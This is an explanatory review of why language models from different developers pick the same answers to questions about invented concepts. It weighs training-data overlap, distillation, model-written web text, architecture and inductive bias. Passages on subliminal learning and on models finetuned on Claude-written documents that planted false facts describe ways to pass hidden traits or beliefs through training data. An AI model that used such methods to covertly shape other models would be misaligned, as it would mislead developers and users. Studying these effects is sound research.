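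The amount of training data could matter simply because it improves this ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' scores as their pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls and they get better at predicting text. MMLU scores stayed around 25 percent until the loss fell below about 2.2, a perplexity of 9, and then began to rise. More text could therefore raise a model's score on invented questions even if no other model had read the same text. However, the letter format isn't the only obstacle, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved smoothly from the start.

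Testing the older models without answer letters could show whether they failed because of the format. In the perplexity test described earlier, which used no letters, four newer models found the intended answer to about half of the context questions. If GPT-NeoX also scored about 50 percent on this test, its failure with letters would be mostly a problem of format. If it stayed near 25 percent, the case for a real difference in imagination would be much stronger. Direct questions would be less useful because even the newer models did only modestly better than chance on them.

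Another useful control would be a question that gives its own answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* uses questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with four colours as options. If a model fails these, its choice of letters can't show what it imagines. Giving the models a few sample questions first might also help, since Robinson and colleagues found that this made models' choices more consistent.

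### Do the models remember these concepts or guess?

Zhou and colleagues searched Google for the concepts in their questions, and more than 90 percent returned no meaningfully relevant results. This is evidence against the explanation that models agree because their pretraining data described the same concepts.

If this is right, memory can't explain much of the agreement. Suppose a tenth of the questions were about concepts every model had read about, and every model got those right. To reach their actual scores, the models would still need to match the intended answer on 49 percent of the other direct questions (0.44/0.90) and 84 percent of the other context questions (0.76/0.90).

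A web search is an imperfect check because training data can include deleted pages and books that Google doesn't show. The same idea may also appear online under another name. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many concepts they searched for or how they judged relevance. But these gaps would have to be very large for memory to be the main explanation.

Zhou and colleagues aren't consistent about what the search result implies. In one passage, they argue that the concepts are probably absent from any training corpus, so shared imagination is likely due to "other parts of the training recipe". Later they say that increasingly similar pretraining data is the biggest factor and that models extrapolate from it in similar ways.

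The later view is more plausible, because text can affect a model's guesses about things the text doesn't mention. Someone who has read a lot of fantasy novels may guess that the orphan in a new one is secretly a prince. Another reader of the genre would probably guess the same, even if they had read different books.

Shared gaps in the data could also lead to shared mistakes. Zheng and colleagues suggest this as a reason different models mistake the same Rust modules for crates. If the training text often mentions a module but rarely explains where it belongs, several models could draw the same wrong conclusion. They didn't test this explanation by changing the training data.

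*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This explains why models make things up, but not why different models make up the same things. Birthdays follow no useful pattern, so two models that don't know one have little reason to guess the same date. But models can use real literary theories to guess what Narrative Resonance would probably claim.

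The most common patterns in the training text don't always determine what a model invents. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines why models write so many stories about characters such as Elias, a lighthouse keeper. It searches the published training data of the language model OLMo 3. Of the 78,958 stories used in post-training, about 3,053 (less than 4 percent) contained any of 11 unusual words typical of models' stories about such characters. Those 3,053 stories make up less than one in a million of the roughly 4 billion documents used in all of OLMo 3's training.

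Two developers' pretraining data could therefore overlap heavily without the overlap causing their models to agree. A few shared documents might matter more, especially if they appear late in training.

### How much text do training collections share?

The thirteen models' developers haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't measure how much it overlaps. Researchers have measured the overlap between public collections, which gives some idea of how similar the private ones might be.

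*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) finds that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, a large public collection, come from C4, a cleaned version of part of Common Crawl. Half of the unique documents in OpenWebText, a smaller collection of web pages, are also in the Pile. But the study finds no matches between the documents in S2ORC and peS2o, two collections of academic papers, and those in the other collections. It suggests that some of the same papers are in several collections but that differences in formatting hide the matches.

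Overlap also varies between collections made from the same archive. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measures overlap between text collections in several languages. In Arabic, the CulturaX collection shares 9.16 billion tokens with C4 but only 0.41 billion with ArabicWeb24. The largest overlaps are between collections filtered from Common Crawl. None of these figures are for English, the language of Zhou and colleagues' questions.

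A single overlap percentage can mislead when two collections differ in size. If a collection of 10 trillion tokens contains all of a 1-trillion-token collection, the overlap is 100% of the smaller collection but only 10% of the larger one.

Models could also agree because their pretraining data is similar, even if they were trained on none of the same documents. Measuring overlap would then miss the cause. Suppose a developer divides a huge collection at random into two halves with no document in common. Both halves would still contain similar textbooks, news stories and exam questions, so models trained on them might well make similar guesses.

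### Do models trained on different data agree less?

No one appears to have trained language models on separate data to see whether they invent the same things. Some studies compare models with different training data in other ways, but most can't separate the effect of data from other causes.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models trained on OpenWebText with models trained on the Pile. During training, both groups go through similar phases in how they predict words. But half of OpenWebText's documents are also in the Pile, so the two groups' data wasn't fully separate.

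*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures whether models attend to the same tokens in a text. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects a prediction. Average agreement was 0.82 between models that differed only in the random numbers used in pretraining, and 0.76 between models from different laboratories with different data. It was 0.01 when the two models read different documents. Changing the laboratory and the data therefore made little difference, but the data may still have overlapped, and similar attention doesn't guarantee similar answers.

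In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models and people picked out sentences from texts. After adjusting for the sentences' positions, the median pair of models agreed more than twice as much as pairs of people (0.093 against 0.040). Pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country (0.095 against 0.090). If shared training data caused the agreement, we might expect pairs from the same country to agree more. But a developer's country is a poor guide to the data it uses, since developers everywhere can use Common Crawl.

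Ability could also make models more alike. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares the variety of 23 models' replies in 13 languages. The uniformity of the replies, relative to people's, depended much more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language such as grammar. But models usually handle a language well when they were trained on a lot of text in it, so ability and data are hard to separate here too.

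Forecast errors are even harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4 omni, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It suggests overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architectures as possible causes but doesn't test them. Some correlation is inevitable because the study subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast. If three models gave every event a probability close to 50 percent, their errors would be almost perfectly correlated, whatever their training data.

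The names of invented characters provide evidence on both sides. *The Ghost Couple* reports that, in its test, Gemini used the name Aris Thorne 93 percent of the time, while GPT models favoured Elara Voss. This difference is hard to explain if the names come mainly from the same pretraining text, and the paper suggests that different stories in later training may be responsible. But in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), 18 percent of the named characters in English stories by 19 models were called Elara. That name isn't among the 100 most popular in the US register used for comparison, so the models aren't simply copying real-life name frequencies.

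### How could an experiment settle the question?

Researchers could start with the models from *DataDecide* (2025), which were pretrained on 25 different collections and come in 14 sizes of up to 1 billion parameters. Each was trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and the release includes more than 30,000 versions saved at different stages of training. Researchers could ask these models questions about invented concepts and compare which options they choose. If overlapping data contributes to the agreement, models whose collections share more text should agree more often, after adjusting for how well each model answers real questions.

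These models are small and probably can't write good questions or reliably answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities the models assign to the text of each option. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) allows for this problem by testing base models both ways and using the better score. Another limitation is that many of the 25 collections come from Common Crawl, so even the least similar ones may have a lot in common.

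A stronger experiment would train larger models from scratch, with the same architecture, training method and amount of text. All the text would date from before chatbots became common, so that models couldn't learn from each other's writing. The researchers would train three pairs of models:

| Training data for the pair | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| The same collection, with different random numbers in training | All documents |
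| Two random halves of one collection | The same kinds of text, but no documents |
| Two collections from different kinds of sources, such as websites and books | Neither documents nor kinds of text |

Each model would write invented questions for its partner after seeing a few sample questions. It would also take a test of real multiple-choice questions, because the comparison is fair only if all the models are about equally good at such tests. This would be hard to achieve for the third pair, since websites and books differ in how many exam questions they contain.

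If the first two pairs matched the intended answers equally often, the agreement wouldn't require shared documents. If the third pair then scored much lower, the kind of text would matter, and Zhou and colleagues would be right that similar pretraining data is an important cause. If all three pairs scored about the same, neither shared documents nor similar sources could be the main reason for the agreement.

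## Did the models learn it from each other's output?

Models might also agree because some of them learned from text that other models wrote. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. They note that some developers may have trained on synthetic data, such as ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT.

Studies from 2026 show that inventions can pass from one model to another through text. But this probably isn't the main reason for the agreement that Zhou and colleagues measured, because base models already show that agreement and most of the tested models' pretraining text dates from before chatbots became popular.

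### How does one model's text reach another?

The most deliberate way is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, explain, the student can learn either from the text that the teacher writes or from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. In the second case, training reduces a quantity such as

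Σ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers every token. The sum is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

Suppose a teacher model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A student model that receives these figures learns immediately that the teacher gives B a higher probability than C. A student that sees only the teacher's chosen letters needs many examples to learn this, and can't learn it at all if the teacher always chooses A. A company that distils a competitor's model usually has only the text, so its own model would pick up faint preferences less efficiently.

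Developers also use other companies' models to write replies for post-training, which is another form of distillation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes unusually openly how the non-profit Allen Institute for AI did this for its language model OLMo 3. The developers had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, write new replies to requests that people had sent to chatbots. They had QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, answer requests that contained precise instructions. They then removed replies that mentioned other AI companies or in which the model called itself something other than OLMo. OLMo 3 came out after the models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, so the paper can't show how those models' developers worked.

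Models can also learn from each other's output without anyone planning it, because people publish text that models have written and developers collect it along with the rest of the web.

A model can influence another's training data without writing any of it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Llama 3 70B to rate the educational quality of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. A small program trained to imitate these ratings then selected 1.3 trillion tokens from a collection of 15 trillion to make a new collection, FineWeb-Edu. According to the paper, Meta used a similar technique for Llama 3's own pretraining data. If several developers' filters favour the same kind of page, their models will learn from more similar text, even if people wrote all of it.

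### Does post-training explain the agreement?

The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did almost as well as post-trained models, so synthetic data in post-training is probably not the main cause.

But a base model may also have been trained on other models' text. Between pretraining and post-training, OLMo 3 went through an intermediate stage that included worked solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, as well as 850 million tokens of mathematical reasoning that GPT-4.1 had lightly rewritten. The model still counts as a base model after this stage. Meta and Mistral AI may have done something similar, so the base models' scores show that the answer model doesn't need post-training, but they don't rule out distillation.

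OpenAI's models are the most likely shared source of training data, because ChatGPT was the first widely used chatbot. If the other three developers had trained on their output, those developers' models should answer questions from OpenAI's models about as well as OpenAI's models answer each other's. The table shows average correctness rates on direct questions, calculated from Zhou and colleagues' rounded figures and excluding models answering their own questions.

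| Who wrote the question? | Answered by the developer's other models | Answered by other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 55% | 55% |
| Anthropic | 54% | 49% |
| Mistral AI | 58% | 60% |
| Meta | 50% | 47% |

OpenAI's row fits this prediction, and Anthropic's and Meta's models have some advantage on questions from their own developer. But Mistral's models also lack this advantage, and the other three companies are unlikely to have all trained on Mistral's output. Mistral's models lack it partly because they are weaker at answering anyone's questions. The pattern is therefore compatible with distillation from OpenAI but isn't good evidence for it.

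An explanation based on distillation must also account for every pairing scoring well above chance. Distillation could make a student agree with its teacher and with the teacher's other students. But a model that had learned from neither the teacher nor its students should do much worse, and none of the thirteen models does. Either every developer used text from a common source, or something else produces most of the agreement.

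### How much model-written text could the models have seen?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Before that, the web contained some text by older language models, but far less. Meta gives March 2023 as the cut-off date for Llama 3 8B's pretraining data, so the data could include at most about four months of text from after ChatGPT's release. Mistral AI doesn't appear to have published a cut-off date for Mistral 7B, but the version that Zhou and colleagues tested came out in December 2023, so its data could include at most about a year of such text.

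GPT-4 is an even clearer case, because the vast majority of its pretraining data ends in September 2021, according to OpenAI, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Yet GPT-4 picked the intended answer on 56 percent of direct questions and 87 percent of context questions, slightly more than the average model. It also picked the intended answer on 86 percent of the context questions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released a year after the version of GPT-4 in the experiment. GPT-4 can't have learned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have learned from text by GPT-4, which might help each of them answer the other's questions.

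Llama 3 70B has a cut-off date of December 2023, later than the 8B version's, so its training data could contain much more model-written text. It scored only 3 points higher on direct questions and 2 points higher on context questions, and its larger size could easily account for that.

To estimate how quickly the web changed, Pew Research Center counted words that chatbots tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "pivotal", in 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. These words appeared 11.9 times per 10,000 words at the start of 2023, 21.4 times in the middle of the year and 25.7 times at the start of 2024. Llama 3 8B's cut-off date falls near the beginning of that rise. The rate has changed little since 2024, and was 26.0 at the start of 2026. People also use these words often, so the figures don't show what share of pages a model wrote.

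Models probably wrote only a tiny share of the text in a collection from early 2023. Suppose a developer drew equally on 80 snapshots of the web, only two of them from after ChatGPT's release. Even if models had written a tenth of the text in those two, model-written text would make up 0.25 percent of the collection (2/80 × 0.1). But the case of a fictional lighthouse keeper suggests that a small share can still have a large effect.

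### Where did Elias the lighthouse keeper come from?

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* traces a set of typical story elements back through a model's training data. The researchers gave each of four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version, for 20,000 stories. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-mini and a 7B version of OLMo 3. Another model then extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings.

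A statistical procedure selected the 11 most typical words from those that at least two of the four models used: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of these words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 percent and "Elias" in 27 percent.

OLMo 3 is the only one of the four with public training data, so the researchers searched that data for the 11 words. They trained a program to separate fiction from other text, and also counted the words in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021. The table gives the number of occurrences per million words:

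| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The three names are more common in the post-training stories than in novels or web fiction, but far rarer than in the models' own stories. "Elias" is 46 times as common in the models' stories as in the post-training stories, and "lighthouse" is about 300 times as common. If OLMo 3 reproduced the mix of stories in its post-training data, about 4 percent of its stories would contain at least one of the 11 words.

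Other models probably wrote most of the post-training stories. About 59,000 of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of requests that people sent to ChatGPT, and *Olmo 3* describes using DeepSeek R1 to write replies to such requests. OLMo 3 may therefore have picked up the name Elias from another company's model. That would explain how the name spread, but not where DeepSeek R1 got it.

One weakness of the comparison with 4 percent is that a model learns which stories suit which requests. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese comics, video games or American cartoons, where the request largely determines the names and the setting. A request that says only "Write a story" leaves them open. If about 3,500 of the 78,958 stories answered such requests, and nearly all the 3,053 stories with typical words were among them, simple copying could produce a rate close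 to 88 percent (3,053/3,500 is about 87 percent).

Some results make this unlikely. When the researchers sorted the stories by topic, the ones with typical words were most concentrated in generic fiction but didn't dominate any topic. The models also showed similar behaviour on more complex requests. A better check would be to count how many replies to open-ended requests in the training data contain the 11 words.

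The typical words become more common in later stages of post-training. They appear in 3 percent of the stories in the first stage, where the model imitates good replies, 8 percent in the next, where it learns to prefer one reply to another, and 11 percent in the last, which rewards successful replies. These later stages can greatly strengthen a slight tendency, so a few hundred stories might have a large effect.

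The researchers speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave safe, old-fashioned stories about lighthouse keepers. Nobody has tested this yet, but if it is right, models from several companies could arrive at similar stories without learning from each other, because they avoid the same things.

### Why do the favourite names differ by developer?

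*The Ghost Couple* shows that Claude, GPT and Gemini models favour different invented names. If the models absorbed each other's inventions easily, these names should converge. Starting in March 2026, the study had nine versions of Claude, ten GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash invent scientists and other experts. Claude's favourite was Elena Vasquez, often with a colleague called Marcus Chen. Gemini's was Aris Thorne, who often appeared with Lena Petrova. The GPT models favoured Elara Voss, who had no regular partner.

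These preferences also change between versions. When asked for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66 percent of replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 6 percent. Each figure comes from 30 requests, so small differences between versions could be chance, but this drop is far too large for that.

Meanwhile, the names were spreading across the web. One website about volcanoes presented Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as its team of experts. The researchers also searched Zenodo, a repository for academic work, for papers from two journals that don't exist. They found 1,655 records, almost all registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although they had not searched for that name.

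These pages show that a model's inventions can get into the sources developers collect training text from, but not that any later model learned the names there. If Claude had learned the name Elena Vasquez mainly from the web, it should have become more common in newer versions, but it became less common. *The Ghost Couple* suggests that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the name, which could hide such an effect, but its only evidence is the decline itself. Most of these pages are also far too recent to have influenced the models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

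### Can one company's model learn another's inventions?

Training a model on another model's text can pass on names the other model uses often. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, examined versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that other researchers had trained on made-up documents. Claude Sonnet wrote the documents, which were meant to teach the models false facts about five unrelated subjects, including baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. Claude also put the same invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, into documents on all five subjects.

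To find out what the models had learned, Brzozowski and colleagues started them off with almost nothing, such as the word "The" or "In", and exaggerated the effect of the extra training. At each step, they scored the possible next tokens as

p_trained(v)² / p_original(v)

Suppose the extra training raised the probability of "Elena" from 0.1 to 2 percent, while another word stayed at 2 percent. The score for "Elena" is 0.02²/0.001, or 0.4, and the other word's score is 0.02²/0.02, or 0.02. "Elena" is now 20 times as likely as the other word, although the trained model gives both words the same probability.

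The name Elena Rodriguez appeared in every model's output. In four of the subjects, 25 to 56 percent of the training documents and 14 to 48 percent of the generated texts mentioned it. Baking was an exception, with the name in only 0.5 percent of the training documents but 49 percent of the generated texts.

This is good evidence that an invention can pass from one company's model to another's, even when their architectures differ. But the extra training used only documents of this kind, many of which repeated the same name, and the method exaggerated whatever the models had learned. Without the exaggeration, the method recovered far fewer of the false facts from the largest model, so the name Elena Rodriguez might rarely appear in ordinary use. A few pages by Claude among trillions of tokens of other text would have a much weaker effect.

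An expert's name is also easier to pass on than an answer about the Zorban faith, because the name is a fixed string that a model can memorise, while the Zorban question is new to every answer model. Training on another model's text would help with that question only if it passed on that model's general way of picking answers that sound right.

### Can preferences pass through unrelated text?

A model can sometimes acquire a general preference from text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student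 for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, students learned from 25,800 lists written by a teacher model that favored cats. The students chose the cat 3 percent of the time when training could change all of their parameters, and 87 percent of the time when it could change only a very small add-on to the model, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

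Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. In one of their experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same standard opening instruction as in training, but in only 13 percent without that instruction. Without any training, the figure was 9 percent. Feng and colleagues disagree that LoRA is essential, because ordinary training can also transfer the preference if the student sees far more examples. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect with ordinary training in a small model.

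For Zhou and colleagues' results, it matters more whether the effect works between different models. Cloud and colleagues believed that the teacher and student had to start from the same base model. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models, including Pythia, a family made for research. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no added preference:

| What the teacher and student have in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
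|---|---|---|
| They are the same Pythia model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting parameters, but training text in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that two versions of OLMo 3 could pick up each other's signals from lists of numbers, but models from different families could not.

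Much of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only these frequencies. The new lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

Even between closely related models, a preference weakens as it is passed on. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of models in which each learned from the previous one's output. The first models showed the added trait in every reply, the next generation in 56 percent of replies, and the tenth generation in 21 percent.

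Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the agreement between different developers' models. If it did, models that started from the same base model should agree far more than others, but sharing a developer adds only a point or two. This test is imperfect because a developer may train each of its models from scratch. However, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 certainly didn't start from the same model, and each still picked the intended answer to 54 percent of the other's direct questions.

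## Could a shared architecture and training method produce it?

Models could also agree because developers build and train them in the same way. Zhou and colleagues describe all thirteen of their models as transformers, a design in which a model can draw on every earlier token when it predicts the next one. If this shared design and training make certain guesses more likely, models from different companies could make the same guesses about things their training data doesn't cover.

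A shared architecture and training method may contribute, but they can't be a sufficient explanation, because older transformers with the same training goal did little better than chance. The evidence from other kinds of language model is mixed, and nobody appears to have tested those models on questions about invented concepts.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a program learns to sort pictures into groups A and B. In the training examples, every picture in A shows a red square and every picture in B shows a blue circle. The program could learn to sort by colour or by shape, and both rules fit all the examples. The rules give different answers for a red circle, which the examples don't include. If the training method favours colour over shape, the program will put the red circle in A.

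Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. If another developer used the same method with entirely different pictures of red squares and blue circles, the new program would also put a red circle in A.

As with the red circle, no training text determines whether a blue comet or an eclipse of twin moons will announce Paulasha's return, so a model's answer depends on how it extends what it has learned.

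### What theory shows about transformers

Zhou and colleagues briefly suggest that models may extrapolate in similar ways because of subtle patterns in the language of their training data or because of the inductive biases of transformers. They cite *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel, 2024) for these biases.

That paper analyses a simplified transformer with a single block of layers and infinitely many parameters. These simplifications make it possible to calculate how much of a pattern the model has learned after N examples:

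λ / (λ + σ²/N)

Here σ² is the amount of noise in training, and λ measures how strongly the model favours the pattern. Suppose σ² is 1. After 10 examples, the model has learned half of a pattern with a λ of 0.1, but only 1 percent of a pattern with a λ of 0.001. After 100,000 examples, it has learned at least 99 percent of both.

Lavie and colleagues show that their transformer favours patterns that don't depend on the order of the tokens. For example, how often a word appears in a text doesn't depend on order, but whether it is the tenth word does. For texts of L tokens, the number of examples needed to learn a pattern grows at least as fast as L^k, where k is 0 for patterns that don't depend on order and higher for those that depend on it more. When k is 2, texts ten times as long require at least about a hundred times as many examples.

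The exact results require data whose statistics stay the same when tokens swap places. Ordinary language doesn't have this property, although Lavie and colleagues found that simple correlations in a collection of Wikipedia articles came close to having it. They leave open whether their results hold for large transformers.

Even if the results hold, they don't predict that a model will prefer the comet to the twin moons. At most, they might help explain why models learn crude rules that depend little on word order, such as choosing an option that repeats a word from the question. The paper shows that transformers can have inductive biases, but not that these biases cause shared imagination.

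### Why did older transformers fail?

GPT-NeoX is also a transformer that learned to predict the next token, yet it scored close to chance on invented questions. A shared architecture and training goal are therefore not enough to produce the agreement.

One possible reply is that the bias appears only in models trained on enough data. A model can't extend a pattern it hasn't learned, such as what literary theories usually claim. GPT-NeoX could also barely answer real multiple-choice questions, so it may share the newer models' preferences despite its low score.

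This reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to test on existing models, because the ones that score well have both the architecture and the data. The reply can still be consistent with Lavie and colleagues' formula, in which more data makes the model's preferences matter less, because that effect applies only to patterns that the data can settle. For example, a million more pictures of red squares and blue circles wouldn't show whether a red circle belongs with the squares or the circles.

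### Models with other designs

Mamba is the best-known state-space model, a design that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. If transformers' answers agree because of their architecture, Mamba's answers should agree with them less.

The most controlled comparison is in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. The researchers trained models of three designs (transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same text in the same order, with six random starts for each design. They compared the probabilities the models gave to words in sentences that weren't in the training data. From early in training, the correlation between models was at least 0.93, both within and across designs.

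This suggests that architecture makes little difference when the data is the same. However, the models had only 130 to 169 million parameters, and much of the correlation comes from simple regularities. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning to the surrounding text explained at least half of the variation in the probabilities for nearly all of training. Models that learn the same regularities may still give different answers about an invented concept.

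Mamba looks less like a transformer when the models being compared are larger and were developed separately. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares Mamba with four transformers by checking whether two models place the same inputs closest together in their internal representations. On one set of inputs, the match rate in the final layer averaged 0.39 between transformers and 0.23 between Mamba and a transformer. On another set, the averages were 0.47 and 0.31. Even the weakest match with Mamba was at least 35 times the chance level, and the gap almost disappeared three quarters of the way through the models.

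*The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how concentrated models' next-token probabilities are in different subject areas. The rankings of these areas were almost identical across three transformer families, with correlations above 0.93, but correlations between Mamba2 and the transformers were 0.58 to 0.72. The models' training data also differed, so neither study isolates the effect of architecture.

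*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* comes closer, because it includes a Mamba model and a transformer from the same family, Falcon. It compares both with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy. The table shows how similar their answers to test questions were, where 0 means no more similar than their accuracy would lead us to expect:

| Pair | Base models | Post-trained models |
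|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

The paper suggests that architecture may matter less than training data and post-training. The base models fit this, since the two Falcon models were more similar to each other than to any other model. But the post-trained Falcon transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral than to Falcon Mamba. The Falcon transformer was also more than twice as similar to Llama and Mistral as Falcon Mamba was in all four comparisons. Architecture could be the reason, but the two Falcon models didn't have identical training data.

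Diffusion language models test the training method instead. They learn to restore text in which many tokens are missing or scrambled, rather than to predict the next token. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The next-token model began 99.8 percent of its stories with the same word. The diffusion model's stories were more varied, and 93.4 percent of their five-word openings were unique.

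The training goal can therefore affect how conventional a model's inventions are, at least in very small models. Someone would have to give both models the same invented questions to find out whether the training goal also affects which option they prefer.

Larger diffusion models seem to differ from next-token models in some ways but not others. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) finds that a diffusion model trained from scratch organises its early layers differently from a next-token model. But *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) reports that a diffusion model can reuse what a model learns from next-token prediction, and then needs only a fraction of the usual training.

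### The same recipe with different random starts

Before training, developers fill a model's parameters with random numbers. If the architecture, training method and data determine how a model extends what it has learned, two models that differ only in these starting numbers should make the same guesses.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differ between models trained with different random seeds, using the same kind of measure that distillation reduces. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, more quickly the larger they were, but the smaller ones never did.

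The models agreed more reliably on common words and on function words, such as "of", than on rare words and words with more content. The options in invented questions differ mainly in their content words, so two runs may agree less about them than they do on average.

A single training run can also go wrong. *PolyPythias* (2025) analyses fifty pretraining runs of small Pythia models and finds that their language modelling is largely stable. But according to *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), two of the nine additional runs of the 410-million-parameter model ended up much further from the others. Both had sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

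### Do models converge on the same picture of reality?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI models are becoming more alike because they are all learning to represent the same world. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. On this view, photographs and captions record the same events in different ways, so a model trained on either should end up with a similar internal representation of how things are related.

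The paper gives three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training has an inductive bias towards simple solutions. As evidence, Huh and colleagues report that better language models are more similar to vision models. They compared which images the vision models placed closest together with which captions the language models placed closest together, and the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. The paper leaves open whether that is a strong match.

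Even this evidence is disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher by chance, because their representations contain more numbers and they have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions and measured how high unrelated pairs scored. After the correction, models still agreed on which items were close together, but the apparent convergence of the overall maps largely disappeared.

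Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

Philosophical objections concern what the similarity means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a correlation between two models' representations can't show what they represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the conclusion that they are converging on an underlying reality.

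Zhou and colleagues present shared imagination as taking the Platonic hypothesis "a step further", from the real world to imaginary content. But that step needs its own explanation, as Huh and colleagues' mathematical model shows. In it, two events get similar representations if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Suppose snow and skis each appear in 1 percent of scenes, and both appear in 0.5 percent. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01 percent, so they appear together 50 times as often as expected by chance. Photographs and written descriptions of those scenes would give the same ratio, and models could learn the relationship from either. But Paulasha has never returned, so there is no such ratio between the event and a blue comet.

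Two models with a perfect description of the world would agree that the Zorban faith doesn't exist. Huh and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may become rarer as models grow. Convergence could still help indirectly. People have treated comets as omens, so models that represent comets and omens in similar ways have similar material for a guess. They would also need similar inductive biases to use that material in the same way.

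### Separating data from architecture

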